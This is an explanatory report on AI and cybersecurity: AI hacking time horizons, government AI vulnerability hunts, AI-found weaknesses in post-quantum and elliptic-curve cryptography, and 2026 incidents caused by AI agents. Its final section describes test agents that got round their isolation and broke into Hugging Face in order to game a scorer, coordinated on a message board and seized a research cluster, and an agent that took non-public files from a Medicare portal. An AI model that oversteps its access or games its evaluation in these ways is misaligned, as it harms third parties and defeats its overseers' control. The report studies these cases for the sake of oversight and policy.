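Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate. AISI measures it at an 80% success rate on short, self-contained hacking problems. By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the older one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether their results marked a faster trend or a single jump.

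The test is also almost too easy to measure the latest models. It contains only six problems that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a strict limit on how much text it could process. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the problems and estimated the times for the rest, so the exact doubling time is uncertain. However, the doubling time for the trend before Mythos Preview stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is removed.

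Other researchers have found similar rates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research calculated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. That figure is based on tests with ten security professionals and a success rate of 50%. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general. Lyptus borrowed METR's method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated methods would be. None of these figures can be used to predict when a model will defeat a network with people defending it.

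### What defenders have gained

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. In a series of weekly hackathons, UK government staff used frontier models to examine public code from nine departments. They recorded 407 findings, including flaws that could have let an outsider bypass a login or run their own code on a government service. The models cost £13,000 to run, about £32 per finding. The models could follow a flaw from one connected service to another, which older scanning software can't do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*.

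Larger pilots followed. In October 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that two pilots had helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities across government systems. Some potential vulnerabilities turn out to be harmless or already under control. A pilot called Project Dromos later counted more than 1,300 across 18 departments. iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* reports that the government had fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of them.

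The pilots show that AI can find real flaws cheaply in systems that already had security teams. They don't show how many flaws remain, or how much harder the systems have become to break into. The Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack in the same period, and the prime minister saw indications that the attackers had used AI.

Searching for flaws with AI also produces false alarms. Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, warns that a model asked to find bugs will report some even if there are none. His company runs about 50 agents on its code, each looking for one kind of flaw, and uses a different model to try to disprove every finding. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* contrasts this with the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos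 Preview found one confirmed flaw, a minor one, in curl's 178,000 lines of code, and Stenberg called the model's launch a marketing stunt. A more hopeful explanation is that earlier AI tools had already found most of curl's flaws, which would mean repeated inspection can make a program hard to attack.

AI also helps defenders notice an attack in progress. GAO reports that security teams use it to analyse network traffic and search large amounts of data. Today's attack agents should be fairly easy to notice, because they work fast and don't try very hard to hide. Ireland's cybersecurity agency therefore recommends decoy systems, which an agent that tries everything is likely to touch. But GAO's experts listed obstacles for defenders, including cost, a shortage of people with AI skills, and the new weaknesses that AI tools bring into a network.

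### The defender's window

OpenAI thinks AI can currently give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, calls this brief period the "defender's window". Companies can offer their strongest models to trusted defenders before attackers have anything as good. OpenAI wants governments to require those who develop, host and use AI to secure their systems, and to pay for repairs that organisations have put off for decades. Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*, argues that if companies act decisively, the internet could become more secure than it has ever been.

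The length of the window depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that the best one it tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the strongest closed models in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months in earlier tests. A software company with early access might find and fix many flaws in its products in that time, but its customers would still have to install the fixes.

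Many attackers aren't waiting for the best models. The FBI found that users of ARTEX, an open-source platform for running attack agents, mostly choose cheap Chinese models. The window therefore does little to help an organisation with weak passwords or years-old software, because older and cheaper models are already good enough to attack it.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the idea. It organised an open letter about the defender's window, signed by more than 100 companies, that asks governments to fund better security for hospitals, water utilities and other essential services. In Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions*, Seemant Sehgal, head of the security firm BreachLock, points out that some signatories would receive this money. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs adds that prominent signatories are shortening the window by building more capable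 models. These objections are reasons to give hospitals money they can spend as they need, instead of subsidies for particular products, but they don't show that the warning is false, as Sehgal acknowledges.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, predict in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. They say that with enough investment, it could strengthen security in the long run. This doesn't entirely contradict OpenAI's more optimistic view of the present, because a large software company with early access to a frontier model may be getting ahead of attackers while a school district falls further behind.

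### Why repair is slower than discovery

Several agents can search a program for flaws at the same time, but much of the repair work has to happen in order. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch, which often means holding a meeting and waiting until it can switch the system off. At the UK hackathons, the first step was delayed because agents produced findings faster than people could check them.

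Security teams would ideally apply the most critical updates within hours, but some organisations take months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity*. Attackers can use this delay, because once a patch is released they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker began work four days after the company published its security advisory and broke into the first real victim less than four hours later.

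A hypothetical example shows why timing matters. A company publishes a patch on day 0, and a hospital needs 30 days to install it. Attackers need 20 days to turn the published information into a working exploit, so the hospital is exposed for 10 days. AI then changes how quickly the attackers, the hospital or both can act.

| Situation | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
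| Before AI | Day 20 | Day 30 | 10 |
| AI speeds up attackers only | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI speeds up both | Day 1 | Day 3 | 2 |

If only the attackers speed up, exposure almost triples. If the hospital also cuts its patching time to three days, it is safer than it was before AI, even though the attackers are now 20 times as fast and the hospital only 10 times. Exposure depends on the number of days between exploit and patch, so defenders don't have to match every improvement in the attackers' speed. A hospital that installed its patches within three days would also have done so before the PaperCut attacker struck.

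The example leaves out two things that favour attackers. One day of exposure is more dangerous if agents can attack hundreds of organisations in that time. Faster patching also doesn't help against a flaw that attackers discover first, because there is no patch to install. Defenders then have to notice the intruder and limit the damage, and the human part of that work is slow. According to Roth, the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour, even if the alert arrives in seconds.

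### What would tip the balance

AI will probably favour attackers in some respects and defenders in others. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examined nine arguments that AI favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and found no single answer for cybersecurity as a whole. Which side benefits more depends on conditions that companies and governments can partly control.

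Defenders start with some strengths. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software that attackers are trying to break. They can inspect a program before anybody uses it, and flaws found then never need a patch. He also argues that skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI. This is persuasive for elite government hackers but less so for unskilled criminals, who have the most to gain.

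A fully general system could help defenders repair flaws, which is where today's tools are weakest. Finding a flaw is a fairly narrow task, but repairing it means reading reports, reproducing the problem, writing and testing a patch, and persuading a supplier or a manager to act. Most of this work can be done at a computer. A system that could do all of it might remove the delay that the UK hackathons revealed, and the third row of the table would become realistic for many organisations. Some flaws would still be hard to fix, such as those in machines that can't stop while patients depend on them or in old equipment whose maker no longer exists. Organisations would also have to trust an AI system to change important software, and a mistaken or manipulated change could cause an outage.

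For attackers, the most valuable improvement would probably be stealth. Today's agents are noisy, and the AISI tests had no active defenders to detect them. In the invented example, where a security team has a 5% chance of stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps, an attacker who makes no other errors finishes 19% of attacks. If greater stealth cut that chance to 1%, the attacker would finish 72% (0.99³²). A test with active human defenders would therefore be better evidence of the balance between attack and defence than another success on an undefended range.

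Timing also matters between countries. Mitre's surprise attack would require one country to have a decisive ability while its enemies had neither the same ability nor time to repair their systems. Such an attack would be less likely to succeed if defenders had early access to new capabilities and repaired flaws soon after they were discovered. Secrecy about new capabilities would make success more likely.

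Basic security measures still decide most outcomes, as The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* notes in its account of a June 2026 joint warning by five intelligence allies, including the United States and Britain. Strong login checks, limited access, prompt updates and tested backups work against both human attackers and AI agents. These measures are hard to put in place at organisations with no security staff, such as a dentist's office or a rural water utility. Cleaveland doubts that free software will be enough for such organisations, citing a study in which water utilities that worked with a human coach were three times as likely to complete a security programme as those that tried it alone.

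## How can progress in mathematics weaken encryption?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of it depends on mathematical problems that experts believe nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. An AI system that becomes good at mathematics may therefore become good at breaking codes, even if its developers only wanted a research assistant. In 2026, Claude models that Anthropic had not built for code-breaking found weaknesses in cryptographic methods. No public evidence shows that anybody can yet use such findings to read protected data.

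### Why encryption depends on hard problems

Two computers that have never exchanged a secret can use public-key cryptography to agree on a key, even if strangers are listening. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related key private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. The two keys are related by a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse.

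RSA, one of the oldest such methods, uses multiplication. A computer can instantly multiply 61 by 53 to get 3,233, and a person can recover the two factors by trying small numbers. The number in RSA-2048 has 617 digits, and no published method could factor it on ordinary computers in any realistic time. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different one-way calculation and needs much shorter keys.

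Digital signatures rely on the same kind of mathematics. Only the holder of a private key can create a signature, but anyone can check it. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a website belongs to a bank, and phones use them to confirm that an update came from the manufacturer. Someone who could solve the underlying mathematical problem could therefore impersonate the bank as well as read its messages.

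Nobody has proved that the mathematical problems behind encryption are hard to solve. Cryptographers trust a method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. A better way of solving the underlying problem can therefore weaken encryption even if the software has no mistakes. Such a weakness is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw because it affects every product that uses the method, and developers may have to replace the method in all of them.

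Governments were already planning to replace some encryption methods because of quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do certain calculations very quickly. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) explains that a good enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves, although today's machines can't break any key in real use. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, are designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024.

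In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, "Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks", which The Paypers (2026) describes as an effort to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. The most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 31 December 2030 and to sign data by 31 December 2031, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. The remaining systems have until 2035.

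### The attack on HAWK

A month later, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a signature method that NIST was considering as an additional post-quantum standard. Claude Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, with several agents working together and a human researcher involved. HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. CyberScoop reports that the model found a mathematical shortcut in the grid that halved the effective strength of HAWK's keys.

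Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength by the number of operations an attacker needs to break it. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's estimate for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. A machine that did a billion operations per second would need about 585 years for 2⁶⁴ operations and less than five minutes for 2³⁸. For the next version up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸, which would still take the same machine about 10 quadrillion years.

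The larger versions therefore remained safe in practice, but HAWK's designers withdrew it. They could have restored its strength by doubling the size of the keys, but its small size was much of its appeal. According to qtonicquantum, a newsletter from a company that sells post-quantum services, they withdrew it 17 hours after publication, though they had known about the attack since June. HAWK had been open to scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review.

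The HAWK case shows that a model can help find a weakness that specialists missed for years, but not that only AI could have found it. People had broken several proposed methods before, and NIST reviews proposals to catch such weaknesses.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

The next results concerned methods that companies already use. NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, ML-KEM, and its main standard for signatures, ML-DSA, both rely on structured lattices. A structured lattice repeats a pattern, so a short key can describe it and computers can work with it quickly, but the pattern also gives attackers something extra to exploit. Even with the shorter keys, lattice methods need a lot of data. According to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025), agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes of communication with one version of ML-KEM and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve method.

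On 16 November 2026, Anthropic showed new findings about lattices to a few outside cryptographers. Rumours began to spread before the findings were public. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, traces much of the early alarm to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote on 25 November that AI companies were almost certainly sitting on cryptographic "bombshells".

Anthropic published four theoretical papers on 30 November, based on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA "asymptotically faster" than earlier methods. This means that the algorithm is faster once the keys are large enough, but the required size may be far larger than any in use.

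A new attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose an old attack on a key of size n takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes n²⁰. The new attack is more than 100 trillion times as fast for a key of size 200, but about 8 billion times slower for a key of size 100, so an attacker would keep using the old one on keys of that size.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the real algorithm. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage when the building blocks of a lattice get larger. Both standards keep their blocks at a fixed size and add more of them for extra strength, which avoids the kind of growth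 that helps the attack most.

The panel expected somebody to improve the attack soon but could not say whether the improvements would ever matter for real keys. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Both Anthropic and the panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum methods. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the panel's statement that a delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

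### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, the National Security Agency, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the methods. They judged the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI abilities.

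In a separate notice the same day, the NSA more bluntly called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, a "significant threat" and urged operators of the country's most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The two assessments are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate or widespread. *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told operators to remove several methods that lack approval for these networks, including some that many websites use, but did not say that anyone had broken them.

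Because the warning came two days after Anthropic's papers, many people assumed the papers had caused it. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found other weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that these were "unrelated" to the lattice papers. The new weaknesses lie in the mathematics and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid but agreed that it posed no immediate threat, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

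Several outside cryptographers have guessed that the method at risk is P-256, an elliptic curve that appears in just over half of newly issued website certificates, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Google announced that from mid-March 2027 Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates use P-256. Mozilla is also moving away from the curve but has no inside information about the discoveries, so its decision doesn't confirm the guess.

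Only a small group can check the undisclosed work, and AI companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, so the companies' actions are better evidence of concern than their announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and disruptive.

### The experts who urged calm

*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still wanted businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) explains that a mathematical breakthrough may not break any real system. For example, mathematicians don't know whether solutions to certain problems are much harder to find than to check. Even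 if they turned out not to be, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficiently somebody could find them in practice. Knodel blames the panic on people who commented before they had seen the results.

Others blamed Anthropic. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left him to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Mert Mumtaz, whose company builds infrastructure for the Solana cryptocurrency, called the affair a "nothingburger".

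Mumtaz was right about the immediate effect of the lattice papers. But five days after the papers appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they held other findings, so the papers did not show everything the models could do. Kobeissi's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a company can keep an attack secret and still tell people whether their banks are safe. After the browser makers' announcement, he still saw no reason to think they knew of a practical break of P-256.

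Attackers rarely need to defeat cryptography, which is another reason for calm. An expert quoted in Infosecurity Magazine observed that they instead attack the way people have implemented it. A criminal who can steal a password does not need a mathematical advance. The organisations most at risk from such advances are those whose secrets a well-funded intelligence agency would wait years to read.

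### Harvest now, decrypt later

An intelligence agency can copy encrypted messages today and read them once somebody finds a way to break the encryption, which security experts call "harvest now, decrypt later". Better encryption adopted in 2030 will not protect a message that was copied in 2026. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), a joint warning with two other US agencies, described this danger years before the recent discoveries, and in December 2026 the NSA wrote that adversaries were already collecting such data.

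Signatures are different because someone who learns to forge a website's signature in 2040 can't go back and impersonate that website in 2026. This is a good reason to protect key exchange first, as the US deadlines do, although old signatures on long-lived documents and equipment still need attention.

Mosca's inequality, named after the mathematician Michele Mosca, turns the problem into a simple sum. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to migrate, and z the number of years until someone can break the old method. Data is exposed if

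x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 15 years and needs 5 years to migrate to a new encryption method. A record encrypted with the old method on the last day of the migration must stay secret until 20 years from now, so a break before then would expose records that still need protection. A break in year 17 would expose records from the last three years of the migration. A break in year 10 would expose records from the whole migration and the five years before it.

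Although the hospital doesn't know z, it only has to decide whether a break within 20 years is likely enough to justify the cost of starting now. Each year of delay adds a year to the period in which a break would do harm. If a UK organisation follows the NCSC's timetable and finishes migrating in 2035, data that must stay secret for 15 years would be at risk until 2050.

Five years may also be optimistic. According to Qryptonic (2025), a security company that sells migration services, NIST found that the full move from an older encryption standard, Triple DES, to its successor took 23 years. With that figure, the hospital's total would be 38 years.

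AI could make it possible to break encryption sooner in two ways. It could reduce the resources that quantum attacks need, and a paper published on 23 November described AI-assisted reductions for a theoretical quantum attack on RSA-2048. It could also find a mathematical attack that works on ordinary computers, in which case slow progress on quantum hardware would offer no protection. One weakness of the inequality is that it assumes data is safe once the migration ends.

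### When the replacement may also fail

HAWK and the lattice papers are reasons to doubt that assumption. Besides Anthropic's quantum algorithm, IT-Administrator mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need only ordinary computers. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. None of this breaks ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but AI has given mathematicians several new lines of attack in a short time.

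One protection is to combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Cryptographers disagree about whether this is worth the trouble. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) disputes an argument from June that ML-KEM is safe enough alone because no known attack exploits its structure at the sizes in use. That is still true of known attacks after Anthropic's algorithm, but the algorithm is a reason for caution about what will be known later. Combining ML-KEM with an elliptic curve would protect data if somebody found a flaw in ML-KEM before quantum computers matured, but the elliptic curve would add little after that.

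Having a variety of algorithms is another protection. NIST's third standard of 2024, SLH-DSA, produces signatures without lattices, and FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes it as a second line of defence based on different mathematics. The review panel wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are slower or bulkier.

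Variety helps only if organisations can change from one method to another. Engineers call this ability crypto-agility. It requires an up-to-date list of where an organisation uses cryptography, and software that can accept a new algorithm without a complete rebuild. In Mosca's terms, agility reduces y. If the hospital could make its next change in one year instead of five, it would have to worry about a break within 16 years rather than 20.

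A browser company can change methods in a few months by sending out an update. Factory controllers and medical devices often contain their own cryptography, so somebody may have to update each model separately or replace the hardware. It is therefore cheapest for an organisation to ask for agility when it buys the equipment. Even perfect agility would not change x or protect any of the hospital's records that an adversary had already copied.

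## What changes when an AI agent causes the incident itself?

Security planners usually choose defences by asking who might want to break into a system, what that person hopes to gain and what risks they will accept. In 2026, AI agents broke into several organisations' systems although nobody had told them to, and no person had picked the victims or wanted the result. These incidents raise the question of whether loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside the authority or oversight of the people responsible for it, is already a practical security problem.

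### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a flawed program and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve hidden text. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without some of the safeguards that protect its public products, because the company wanted to measure what they could do. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

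The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected login credentials. They also entered an application run by another company's customer, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, 11 days after the agents first found working Hugging Face credentials.

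OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had received an impossible task by mistake.

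Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flags by cheating. But they expected the automatic scorer to read their records and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The outside review can't fully confirm this. OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the review lists the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the damage among the questions they did not examine.

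### The Medicare portal

A month earlier, another internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public files from a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

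OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among what the agent retrieved, which contradicts OpenAI's notice. Nobody has reported that patients' details leaked.

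OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company didn't notify the victim, Services Australia, until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice to an email address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of the incident for nine days. The public heard on 24 September.

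Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor. His government's media release still called the incident "unacceptable" and the disclosure "inadequate", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government did not publish the review's findings, and that Albanese cited national security as the reason. Outsiders can see the recommendations, but without the findings they do not know what the reviewers think went wrong.

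### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The law firm Sibenco explains that the models had internet access Anthropic had not meant to give them. This mistake in setting up the tests is a simpler explanation than OpenAI's.

### Who is responsible

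In all three cases the developer was running its own model on its own computers, so it is clear which company was responsible for the damage. Many future cases will be less clear. Suppose a travel agency rents an agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's model, and the agent breaks into an airline's booking system to find a cheaper fare. The model's developer could blame the software firm for removing a safeguard, the software firm could blame the travel agency for a careless instruction, and the travel agency could say it only asked for a ticket. Edison describes the same problem in legal terms, noting that the parties can dispute whether the cause was a defective design, weak safeguards, improper deployment or a failure of the model itself.

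Criminal law is also hard to apply, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew. The agent is not a person, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter the Medicare portal. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that an Australian taskforce examined whether the company had broken the law, though government sources thought from the start that this was unlikely. The federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

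Under Recommendation 8 of the Australian review, officials would consider criminal penalties for companies that flagrantly ignore safety regulations. They would also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model that does harm, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". This offence would avoid the problem of intention, because a court would examine the company's precautions rather than anyone's state of mind. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared the present gap to a gun owner's excuse and said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

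Whether a developer could be convicted would depend largely on what counts as reasonable. A developer that ignored repeated warnings would be easy to convict, while one whose model did something no expert had foreseen might not be. The proposed offence also covers only the company that developed the model, so it would not apply to the software firm or the travel agency in the example. Albanese did not answer directly when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

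### Deterrence without an attacker

Governments deter human hackers by threatening to punish them, and organisations deter them by making a break-in too difficult to be worth the effort. Threats of punishment have no obvious effect on an AI agent, which cannot go to prison and has no money to lose. A government has to threaten the company behind the agent instead. That can make the company more careful, but it can't deter an accident the company doesn't foresee.

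Fines may also be too small to matter. Bot Mutiny quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough" and wants the people who run them to face criminal liability. But severe penalties for incidents would give companies a reason not to look for them, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its old records.

Good security often makes a burglar give up, but OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. Before July, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In the Medicare case, the first organisation's defences held, but they did not protect the health system as a whole, because the agent went on to a second organisation.

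The closest substitute for deterrence is training, in which developers reward some behaviours and not others. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping.

### Attribution

Investigators trying to identify a hacker look at techniques, targets and who stood to gain. When an AI agent caused the incident itself, looking at who stood to gain can mislead them. A company whose research data disappears might suspect a competitor or a foreign government, when the cause is a test that went wrong at a company with no interest in the data.

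Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in but needed OpenAI's help to learn who. OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If OpenAI had not kept good records or had not made that request, the case might have remained unsolved.

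Once investigators find the right company, they can learn more about an agent's reasons than they usually learn about a person's. OpenAI gave the outside reviewers about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The reviewers learned from these transcripts that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in Hugging Face's data. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, had similarly concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

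But the developer holds this evidence and can decide who sees it. METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived anyone, which part of the training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Without such investigations, a government could blame its own deliberate attack on a runaway agent, and the victim would struggle to disprove the claim.

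### Reporting and speed

OpenAI was not obliged to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify.

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider requiring companies to report AI safety problems, including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", within a fixed time. Recommendation 4 is to find ways to encourage reports of incidents and near misses, such as protection for companies that come forward. Australia already limits how government agencies can use information that companies volunteer about ordinary cyberattacks. The government plans to put its mandatory protections in a 2027 bill, which would allow a new regulator to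 impose penalties and arrange independent evaluations of models.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had been required to report within three days of documenting the breach, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. A deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident, so security controls at every stage of a model's development could do more than rapid notification, another of the six obligations the government is considering. The government also needs an address where somebody reads urgent reports immediately.

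Including near misses would matter more for cases like Hugging Face. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the May observation was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. A duty to report near misses might have forced somebody to collect and explain these warnings.

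Agents can spread an incident before people can meet to discuss it. More than 50 agents found the July message board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. On 11 July, one agent shared a promising method of attacking Hugging Face. After another agent confirmed that it worked, hundreds abandoned other projects to use it. Human criminals can't recruit accomplices that quickly. These agents were mostly copies of one model, so a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade many others.

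OpenAI's security alerts did not expose the activity until 19 July. The company now expects staff to pause a run after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants shutdown to be automatic. The attack grew over hours, so a 30-minute limit could stop a similar one early, but only if the alert comes at the beginning.

### Loss of control or a badly run test?

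On one reading, these incidents are early examples of a danger that will grow as systems become more general. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot and reports that cheating has become more complex as models have become more capable. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that agents had behaved dangerously and "contrary to instructions", according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

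On the other reading, companies ran powerful hacking tools in poorly isolated test environments and did not monitor them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The Medicare portal had a flaw that a human hacker could also have used. Anthropic's tests fit this reading best, because a model that someone has connected to the internet by mistake may not be able to tell where the test ends.

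In early July, OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected system, which also erased the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and were back on the internet. This somewhat supports the first reading, because fixing the set-up should stop the incidents if the second reading is the whole explanation. But it isn't a fair test, because the people who made the repairs did not understand what the agents had been doing.

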